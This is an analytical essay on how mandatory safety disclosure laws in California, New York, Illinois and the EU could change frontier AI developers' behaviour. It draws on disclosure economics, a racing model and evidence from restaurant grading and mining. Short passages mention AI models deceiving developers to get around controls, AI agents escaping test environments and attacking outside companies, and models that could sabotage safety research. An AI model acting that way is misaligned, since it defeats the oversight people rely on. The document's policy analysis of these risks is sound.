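# Whether Publishing Specific Safety Data Changes What Frontier AI Developers Do

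## What targeted disclosure is and what AI developers must publish

Companies that build advanced AI models publish documents about how safe those models are, and some of these documents are much easier to check than others. Suppose one company writes that its staff "extensively tested" a new model before release. Suppose another writes that its model gave usable help with 2 of the 100 requests in a named test about biological weapons, and that it will not release a model that helps with more than 5. Readers could show almost nothing in the first company's statement to be wrong, but they can hold the second company to its limit and compare its result with the one for its next model.

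Governments have long required organisations to publish checkable facts in the hope of changing how those organisations behave. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) calls this "targeted transparency". A government compels companies or agencies to disclose information in a standard format for a specific purpose, such as reducing a particular risk or improving a public service. One of the paper's examples is the US Affordable Care Act of 2010, which requires calorie counts on menus but does not regulate recipes. The aim is to reduce obesity by influencing both what diners order and what restaurants serve. Outsiders can take the same approach without a law by pressing a company to publish specified facts in a set format, with the aim of changing something it does.

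Targeted transparency is narrower than openness in general. Weil and colleagues contrast it with right-to-know policies such as the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, and with efforts to make government data available as an end in itself. Those policies can succeed even if nobody acts differently afterwards, but targeted transparency is meant to change behavior, so a calorie disclosure law fails if it has no effect on what people eat. Targeted transparency also differs from ordinary regulation, which prescribes conduct. A regulator could forbid the release of any model that fails a certain test, whereas a pure disclosure rule makes the company publish the result but lets it decide whether to release the model, knowing that others can see the result.

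Weil and colleagues advise policymakers to look for an alternative to targeted disclosure when no consensus metric exists, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks the capacity to oversee the system. The first condition is a problem for AI. A calorie is the same unit in every restaurant, but the laws on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) let each developer define its own danger levels, and none of the laws names a common test.

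Even a clear fact may have no effect on the organisation that publishes it. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox questioned the common assumption that transparency produces accountability. He argued that exposure works through shame, and that the shameless may not be vulnerable to it. He thought it more useful to ask which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions, so he divided each into two kinds. Disclosure is clear if it reliably shows how an organisation behaves, and opaque if it does not. Accountability is soft if the organisation only has to give answers, and hard if it also faces consequences.

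"Extensively tested" is opaque in Fox's sense. The figure of 2 in 100 might be clear, but even an exact number is opaque if the model behaves differently outside the test or the company picked an easy test. Accountability is a separate matter, because a company can publish an excellent, honest figure that nobody ever asks about. A company faces soft accountability if it has to explain to a legislative committee why its figure rose from 2 to 4, and hard accountability if a regulator can fine it for exceeding 5.

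### Four kinds of safety document

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out in advance how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Its central element is the capability threshold, a level of ability or behaviour at which the developer promises a stated safeguard or a halt. The hypothetical limit of 5 requests in 100 is a crude example.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, comes out with a particular model and covers its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. An outsider would look there for signs that the developer did what it promised in its framework.

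The other two kinds go to officials. In an incident report, a developer informs a public authority of a critical safety incident, as the law defines it. In a report on internal use, it summarises the catastrophic risks from models it runs internally. Internal use needs separate treatment because of how the laws define release. Under California's law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use triggers no public report, no matter how capable it is or how much of the company's work it does.

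### The duties in four legal regimes

California legislated first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York lawmakers rewrote the act in early 2026, and the wording in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's, often clause for clause.

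Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The act generally takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. It is less certain which duties start later. In the version before signing, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 2028 date applies to the framework and a yearly audit. A National Law Review summary of the signed act also lists reports on new models and on incidents as starting in 2028.

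The three state laws cover nearly the same companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. All three laws also target catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. Much of what people worry about in AI falls outside this definition, so a developer could satisfy all three laws while leaving its chatbot's effect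 on lonely teenagers out of its risk assessments.

The European Union, by contrast, has a voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out steps developers can take to comply with the EU AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. The EU's list of risks overlaps with the American one but adds harmful manipulation. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office, and publish summaries where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

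| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, from January 2026 | Public and "in detail", from January 2027 | Public, from January 2028 | AI Office, with public summaries where necessary, since August 2025 |
| Report with each new model | Public, at or before release, from January 2026 | Public, at or before release, from January 2027 | Public, at or before release; from January 2027 on the bill's wording, January 2028 according to the National Law Review | AI Office, with public summaries where necessary, since August 2025 |
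| Incident report | State emergency office only, within 15 days, from January 2026 | Department of Financial Services only, within 72 hours, from January 2027 | State emergency agency and attorney general only, within 72 hours; same doubt about the start | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, since August 2025 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | State emergency office only, normally every three months, from January 2026 | Department of Financial Services only, normally every three months, from January 2027 | State emergency agency only, normally every three months, from January 2027 on the bill's wording | No separate quarterly summary |

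In all three states, the deadline drops to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, signatories have had to meet the Code's expectations since August 2025, but Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would begin enforcing them in August 2026.

Under the American laws, developers publish their promises and test summaries but send accounts of what went wrong to officials. Each state exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. Each will also compile a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and send it to the legislature and governor, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Such a report might show that incidents happen but is unlikely to show how any one company behaves, which makes it opaque in Fox's sense. Officials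 who have the original incident reports can still demand answers from the developer, but customers and journalists don't see those reports and so can't respond to them.

A different problem with the public documents is that the laws specify little about their content. California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting had been inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the duties themselves are looser. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works). With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. "Extensively tested" would presumably fail as a summary of results. But SB 53 sets no minimum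 level of detail, so a paragraph of reassuring prose might well comply, whereas a calorie-labeling law would require a number.

New York requires somewhat more, since a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics. The state's AI office may also consider requiring developers to publish more, including information after an incident, under a separate provision reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to collect with software but won't make two developers' figures comparable if they ran different tests.

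These laws only partly meet Weil and colleagues' definition of targeted transparency, because they compel disclosure for a specific purpose but mostly lack a standard format. Unlike a pure disclosure rule, they also require a large developer to comply with the framework it has written and published, on pain of civil penalties. This could make a published limit more valuable to readers, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer "we will apply appropriate safeguards" to "we will not release above 5 in 100", since only the numerical promise is easy to break.

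Two more provisions affect how far a reader can trust the documents. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. They may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

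The EU Code and the state laws define reportable incidents differently. The theft of a model's weights is reportable under the EU Code as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the state laws list it only if it results in death or bodily injury. One category in the state laws requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. After AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside companies in 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend a wider definition, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026).

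The governor's office announced those recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include broader incident reporting and baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies. They are still proposals, and SB 53's reporting duties remain in force. California did enact two laws on independent AI auditors in September. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its reporting portal and asks for internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. At the end of November, FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed the Illinois law as taking effect in January 2027.

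### Three outcomes to keep apart

People who say that these duties, or campaigns with the same aim, change what frontier developers do may mean different things. They may mean that a developer publishes more, such as a failure rate where it previously wrote "extensively tested". They may mean that the published number improves, for example from 2 failures in 100 to 1 in 100. Or they may mean that the developer becomes safer, so that its models and its decisions about them pose less danger in practice.

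None of these guarantees the next. The failure rate can fall because the company trained its model on questions like those in the test, or switched to an easier test with a similar name. Weil and colleagues warn in general terms that companies subject to disclosure rules may improve some measures without changing the underlying outcomes. A developer can also become safer without publishing anything, for example by quietly delaying a dangerous model.

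The laws in the table most directly affect how much developers publish. Filing every document on time shows only that a developer has published more. Showing that the number improved requires results from the same test, run the same way, on successive models. Safer conduct is harder to establish. It requires evidence that the developer acted differently, such as by postponing a release or adding a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped, and some reason to think the disclosure caused the change.

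## How publishing safety data could change a developer's decisions

Publishing a failure rate can make a model safer only if somebody reads the figure and responds in a way the developer cares about, or if the developer expects that somebody will. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, calls this sequence the action cycle.

Suppose a developer's new system card reports that a model gave usable help with 4 of the 100 requests in a test about biological weapons, up from 2 for its predecessor. Five things have to happen before that figure leads to a safer model:

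1. A reader notices the figure.
2. The reader understands it, which here means checking that the company ran the same test both times.
3. The reader acts, perhaps by holding up a contract.
4. The developer notices the action and connects it with the figure.
5. The developer responds by making the model safer, and not by (say) leaving the test out of the next system card.

Even if each step is likely, the whole sequence may not be. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five happening is about 17% (0.7⁵). A well-written system card that raised the second step's chance from 70% to 90% would raise the total only to about 22%.

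Having many readers helps more. Five readers, each with an independent 17% chance of completing the whole chain, would give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. But real readers aren't independent, because many of them hear about a system card from the same few news stories, and they all depend on the same managers at the end of the chain.

Published data can provoke a strong reaction that doesn't serve the purpose of publishing it. Fung and colleagues say that a policy has "effects" if people change what they do because of it, and is "effective" only if those changes advance its purpose. Their example is a shopper who reads the nutrition label and switches to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The equivalent for AI would be a customer who sees the figure of 4 in 100, is alarmed, and moves to a rival that publishes no figure.

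### Who could act, and what the developer would see

| Reader | What they could do | What the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Delay a purchase, switch supplier, write safety conditions into a contract | A stalled deal, often with a stated reason |
| Consumers | Cancel or switch to another chatbot | A dip in subscriptions with many possible causes |
| Investors | Ask questions, press for changes, offer less money | Awkward meetings before a funding round |
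| Staff | Object, refuse work, resign, go to the authorities | Colleagues complaining or leaving |
| Rivals | Advertise a better figure, copy a safeguard, test the product themselves, speed up | Competitors' marketing and releases |
| Insurers | Raise a premium, exclude a risk, refuse cover | A quote with a price on it |
| Press | Publish a story | A request for comment, then the story |
| Regulators | Demand an explanation, investigate, seek a fine | An official letter with a deadline |
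| Litigants | Use the figure to argue that the company knew of a danger | A lawsuit and demands for documents |

Of these readers, consumers are probably the least likely to change a developer's decisions. According to Fung and colleagues, people use new information when they can understand it, it helps them get something they want, and it fits the way they already make decisions. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles meet all three conditions, because restaurants must display an A, B or C in the window, where diners see it as they choose where to eat. People choosing a chatbot see no comparable grade. Buyers also learn little about their own risk from the figure about biological weapons, since subscribers are no more likely than anyone else to be victims of an attack.

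Readers also need an alternative. Fung and colleagues point out that a hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. They also describe the data sheets on hazardous chemicals that US employers must give their workers. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained, and those who understood them often had no easy way to change jobs or get the chemicals replaced. Only a few developers sell frontier models, and the best model may be far more capable than the rest, which could make customers reluctant to switch over safety data.

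Business customers, insurers and regulators look more promising. They employ people to read technical documents, and they already have procedures, such as supplier reviews, in which they could use a failure rate. They also tend to say why they are unhappy, which helps with the fourth step, because a company can easily misread a reaction that comes without an explanation. Fung and colleagues imagine a cereal maker that blames falling sales on a competitor's advertising when shoppers are avoiding the sugar.

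Publishing safety data also has less effect on a decision that has already been made. US law makes large employers give 60 days' notice of a plant closure, but the notice rarely changes the decision because they have already made it. A system card published on launch day has a similar problem, since training is over and the developer has a strong incentive to go ahead with the release. Readers can still influence what the developer does next, and AI developers can respond faster than carmakers, which needed three or four years to redesign a car after learning of a poor rollover rating. An AI developer can add a safeguard to a released model in days and may release another model within months.

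Readers of published data also have more influence over a company at certain times. US banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race and neighbourhood. Fung and colleagues found that bank executives become highly sensitive to those figures when they want to merge with another bank, because regulators then review their record of lending to poorer communities. A developer that is raising money or bidding for a large government contract might be similarly sensitive to its safety data for a few weeks.

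### When a reaction is worth a change of course

A developer that considers only its own costs will change course when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of a response, *L* is what the response would cost the developer, and *C* is the cost of changing, including any delay.

Suppose managers think there is a 17% chance that the 4-in-100 figure will lose them $200 million in contracts. The expected loss is $34 million. Getting the rate back down to 2 in 100 would take $5 million of work and a two-week delay that costs $40 million in sales. That is $45 million to avoid $34 million, so they release the model as it is. If they put the chance of losing the contracts at 25%, the expected loss would be $50 million and they would do the work. (This assumes that the work would remove the whole risk. If some customers would leave anyway, *p* should be only the part of the risk that the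 change removes.)

Nearly all of *C* in this example is the cost of delay. Without the delay, the developer would have fixed the problem even if the chance of losing the contracts were only 3%. So disclosure should fairly often lead developers to make cheap changes, such as adding a filter or rerunning a sloppy test, and much less often to postpone a release. Legal penalties alone are unlikely to change the decision, since SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation.

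The formula covers only what publication adds to any existing concern about catastrophic risk. Many people at these companies say they care about that risk for its own sake, and a manager who does will make some changes that don't satisfy the formula.

### Effects that need no reader

Publishing data can change a company before anyone outside reads it. Fung and colleagues report that after legislation made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some told researchers they had focused on the total for the first time. To publish a number, a company has to define it, collect it and make somebody responsible for it, and a senior person then sees when it rises.

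Reporting a safety figure can inform a frontier developer's leaders only if they don't already know it. They presumably know their main test results. They may know much less about what their models do inside the company, so the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use could inform them more than the public system cards do, even though only officials receive the summaries.

Managers and staff may also act because they expect a reaction. Weil and colleagues describe chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution before the public or the press had responded to the new reports, and water agencies that did much the same with contaminants (the next section covers the size of such effects). A review of *Full Disclosure* in The American Prospect likewise suggested that expecting bad publicity or lost revenue may sometimes be enough to prompt action. In the formula, *p* is what a manager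 believes, so it can be high even if no reader would have noticed.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) hope that mandatory reporting of safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, and could push less cautious ones to invest more in it. An engineer who knows that a result will appear under the company's name has a reason to fix the problem first, but also a reason to choose an easier test. The fear of publishing a bad result may also fade, because if nobody reacts to the first three, managers will expect no reaction to the fourth.

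### What silence should reveal

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that markets could work without a disclosure requirement, because companies with good figures would publish them willingly and buyers would treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five sellers have products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer who knows their quality. If none of them publishes proof of quality, buyers will pay only the average, 60. The sellers at 100 and 80 can get more by publishing, so they do. The average among the remaining three is then 40, so the seller at 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, and the seller at 40 publishes. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product is worth 20. Economists call this process unravelling.

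However, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and concluded that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice. One reason, which the accounting theorist Ronald Dye identified in 1985, is that a silent seller may have no information to disclose. Suppose the example had five more sellers who had never tested their products, which are worth 60 on average. They would stay silent because they couldn't prove anything. If the sellers at 40 and 20 also stayed silent, the seven silent products would be worth about 51 on average. The seller at 40 would then have no reason to disclose, and the seller at 20 would get more than twice what the product is worth, because buyers couldn't tell which silent sellers had tested their products.

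In the model in Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017), sellers disclose less when the damages for concealment are higher or when they are more likely to be caught. If the damages go to the buyers, buyers will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more attractive.

Unravelling also requires buyers who notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player knew a fact and could reveal it or keep quiet, and another player had to respond. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they were doing. Some buyers may not even know that a harmful effect is possible. In the model in *Information Disclosure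 and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), the more of these customers a monopolist has, the less likely it is to disclose.

Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several qualities and customers want different things, a firm with a high-quality product may stay silent even if disclosure costs nothing. Firms that do disclose may not disclose much. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A system card that reports only that a model is "below the threshold" gives a pass/fail result, so readers can't tell how far below the threshold the model was.

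A frontier model has many risks, its buyers have heard of only some of them, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer ran a given test. These conditions include nearly every known reason for unravelling to fail. If a system card doesn't mention whether the model can sabotage safety research, for example, the developer may have found something alarming, found nothing and not bothered to report it, or never tested for it.

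### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A disclosure law is supposed to solve this by making companies publish unfavorable safety data too. But because companies can only publish what they know, the law can also give them a reason not to look for problems.

Suppose a product is safe with probability 0.8. Buyers will pay 100 if they know it is safe and 40 if they know it is unsafe. For an untested product they will pay the average, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Suppose also that the law requires any firm that tests to publish the result. A firm that spends *k* on a test has an 80% chance of selling at 100 and a 20% chance of selling at 40, which is worth 88 − *k* on average. It would get 88 without testing, so it doesn't test, however cheap the test is.

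Voluntary disclosure works differently because a firm can test its product and hide a bad result. Suppose a test costs 5 for half of the firms and 50 for the other half, and only the first half test. One firm in ten then finds that its product is unsafe and doesn't publish the result. Buyers can't tell these firms from the five in ten that never tested, so they pay every firm that publishes nothing the average value for the group, which is 80. A firm that tests can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96 before the cost of the test, while a firm that doesn't test gets 80. Testing is therefore worth 16 to a firm, which covers a cost of 5 but not 50.

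Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, proved more generally that firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. The example shows both reasons. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with bad news can stay silent and get 80 instead of 40, while a firm that never tested gets 80 instead of 88 because buyers suspect it of hiding something. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had already described the paradox that sellers test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory.

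The example exaggerates by assuming that a firm with a duty to disclose gains nothing from a test. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, so some firms will still pay for tests, but fewer than if they could stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell also did not conclude that voluntary disclosure is better overall. Firms learn more under it but withhold the worst findings, and either rule can be better. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell found that people investigate too much when they are free to stay silent, and he favoured a duty to disclose for sellers.

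The result changes again if a firm can fix what it finds. Suppose making an unsafe product safe costs 30. Under a duty to disclose, a firm with a bad result will repair the product, because it then earns 100 − 30 = 70 instead of 40. A test is now worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 − 88 = 6, so the firms that can test for 5 do so and repair every flaw they find. Under voluntary disclosure the same firms test, but a firm with a bad result leaves the flaw in place, because it can sell the product for 80 without disclosing the result and would earn only 70 after a repair.

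| Cost of repair | Most a firm will pay for a test under a duty to disclose | Most it will pay if disclosure is voluntary | What it does with a flaw under a duty to disclose | What it does with a flaw if disclosure is voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair impossible | 0 | 16 | Publishes it and sells at 40 | Hides it and sells at 80 |
| 30 | 6 | 16 | Repairs it | Hides it and sells at 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Repairs it | Repairs it |

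So the duty does the most good when testing is cheap and flaws cost a moderate amount to fix. If the test cost 8 instead of 5, the duty would stop these firms from testing, and none of them would repair anything. Under voluntary disclosure they would still test, but they wouldn't make repairs either unless their managers had some other reason to.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, add the complication that sellers often have suspicions before they test. Their example is a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to check. Suppose a firm thinks its product has only a 50% chance of being safe, while buyers assume 80%. If a safe product sells for 100 and repairing an unsafe one costs 30, the firm can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85 from testing under a duty to disclose. It gets 88 for an untested product, so it would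 not test even if the test were free. A firm that is 95% sure of its product would pay up to 10.5 for the test. The duty thus encourages testing by confident firms and discourages it among doubtful ones, which need it most, at least until buyers learn to distrust untested products.

Kolt and colleagues list the risk that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously, and they propose legal protection for companies that report in good faith. A bad result can reduce a developer's sales and may also trigger the expensive safeguards promised in its framework. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has written about the resulting pressure to declare that a model lacks the capabilities that would require those safeguards.

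A developer has to study a model's abilities to sell it, so it can hardly remain completely ignorant of them. It is more likely to skip the harder versions of a test, such as one in which specialists spend a month trying to get around the safeguards. Other people can sometimes run those tests. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, note that firms have an incentive to test competitors' products and expose violations to get the products blocked from sale. An AI company that avoids a test on a public model risks having a rival publish the result, but it doesn't face this risk with a model that only its own staff can use.

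Another difference is that the harm in these economic models falls on the buyers, so bad news lowers the price. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who had never bought it, so bad news about that risk may reduce a developer's sales less than news of an ordinary defect would. The developer would then have less reason to avoid testing for the risk, but also less reason to fix the problem.

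Liability could in principle solve this problem entirely. If firms had to pay for all the harm they caused, whether or not they were careless, buyers wouldn't care about the risk and a firm would lose nothing by revealing it. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure would then be equivalent. But this depends on the firm being able to pay, and no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

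The more direct remedy is to require the tests. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose everything, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage them from investigating. Regulators know too little to have that control, and their testing rules tend to be narrow. For instance, US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. The American frontier AI laws are even looser. They name no common test, and come close to requiring developers to disclose without requiring them to test.

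### When rivals are reading

A developer's competitors probably understand its system card better than any other readers, and they may respond by hurrying. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to another. At maximum enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

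Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and each team's capability could lie anywhere between 0 and 3. If neither team knows any capability, not even its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster, because luck in capability matters too much for cutting corners to be worthwhile. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will cut corners, and the chance of disaster is about 15%. If both capabilities are public, the chance is about 30%.

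The public case is the worst because the teams can see when the race is close. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. The trailing team knows that it will lose unless it cuts its safety, and it has no reason not to cut it to 0. The leader knows this too, so it lowers its own safety level to 0.2 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If it had been ahead by more than 1, it could have been perfectly safe and still won.

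Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger, but the size of the effect depends on the values assumed in their model. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, so that cutting corners counts for as much as capability, the chance of disaster is about two thirds whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's. The model is also very simple, with a single race, a winner who takes everything, and no customers, regulators or later AI models. No team can make a binding promise about safety.

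That last omission matters for disclosure because the harmful information in the model is about capability, and information about safety could have the opposite effect. If a leader knew that its closest rival was keeping an expensive safeguard and would face penalties for dropping it, the leader would have less reason to drop its own.

In practice, safety data is hard to separate from commercially sensitive data. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about risks and safeguards with each other and with independent experts, but tell only governments about training methods and upcoming models. They concede that these categories overlap considerably. The success rate in a biological weapons test is safety data, but it also measures the model's knowledge of biology. A rival can learn even more from a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, since the same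 skills make a model good at ordinary programming. Figures on safeguards, such as how often the filters catch a forbidden request or how long the company takes to spot someone misusing the model, reveal much less about which developer is ahead.

Timing probably matters as much as content. Once a model is on sale, rivals can measure its abilities themselves, so a system card adds little to what they know about how their own models compare. But they could learn how far behind they are from a report on a model still used only inside the company. Keeping the internal-use summaries confidential therefore withholds the figures most likely to intensify the race from competitors, though it also withholds information from journalists and customers.

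## What disclosure rules did in other industries

Economists have studied disclosure rules for restaurants, mines, workplaces and water suppliers. The best of these studies compare organisations that came under a rule with similar ones that didn't, which helps separate the effect of disclosure from other changes at the time. Several also count injuries or illnesses, so they can test whether people became safer or only the published number improved.

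### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows are the best-known success of a disclosure rule, and Fung and colleagues treat them as a model for other policies. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest inspection. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results at the door.

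Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score before restaurants had to post grade cards. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also reported that hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100 and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

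The revenue finding has a reasonable comparison group, because inspectors arrived at random times and some restaurants got their cards months after others. The finding about scores has no comparison group, because every restaurant received a card at its next inspection. The average score rose by about 15 points between 1996 and 1998, but Jin and Leslie attributed about 10 of those points to two changes in how inspectors calculated it. Inspectors may also have become more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie used the hospital figures to rule this out, because lenient grading would not reduce the number of diners admitted to hospital.

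Sixteen years later, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) overturned the hospital finding. The paper extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added state records of reported illness. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Illness then fell across Southern California as the outbreak ended. In 1998, the first year of the grade cards, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

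As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and got almost the same estimated effect. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected an error in how the original model handled time trends, the estimated effect was close to zero.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the decline was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They pointed out that it was still pronounced when compared with central and northern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. Such spillovers seem unlikely to explain much, because restaurants in Orange County would have had to improve at least as much as those in Los Angeles without posting grades. Ho and colleagues also looked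 for spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence from Los Angeles still suggests that diners respond to a clear grade and that published scores rise when they do. But it no longer shows that the food became safer, and without the hospital data it is hard to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, which could reflect better hygiene, softer grading, or both. Ho had earlier found that New York's inspectors differed so much from each other that the city's grades were unreliable.

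This matters beyond restaurants because many people relied on the illness finding. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after 2003, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Safety records that were already public

The evidence from mining is better. It comes from a mine safety section of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis. A senator from West Virginia added the section to the bill after an explosion at the state's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. It required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety citations in their financial reports, and to file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

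Anyone could already look up these citations on the mine regulator's website, though few people did, so the rule tested whether it matters where the same information appears. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners didn't have to file with the SEC. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% more at the SEC-registered companies' mines, and injuries fell by 13% more.

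The fall in injuries is important because the new filings were almost entirely about citations. A company that only wanted a better-looking report could have argued with inspectors or tidied up before they came, but neither would have prevented an injury. The improvement is also more believable because coal mines produced less per hour worked, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue.

Investors seem to have been the readers who mattered. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% around the time of an imminent danger notice. Mutual funds also sold shares. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that their holdings fell more than twice as much as when the danger order appeared only on the regulator's website. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing reacted most strongly.

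The main weakness is that large listed companies may have faced more public anger than small private ones after the Upper Big Branch disaster, and so would have improved faster even without the new rule. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at 2006, when fatal accidents in West Virginia led to a different mine-safety law that applied to every mine. The two groups of mines reacted to that law in the same way, and their records had moved in parallel for a decade before 2010. This makes the explanation less likely, but the 2006 accidents were smaller, so the test can't rule out a different reaction to a larger disaster.

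### What one press release was worth

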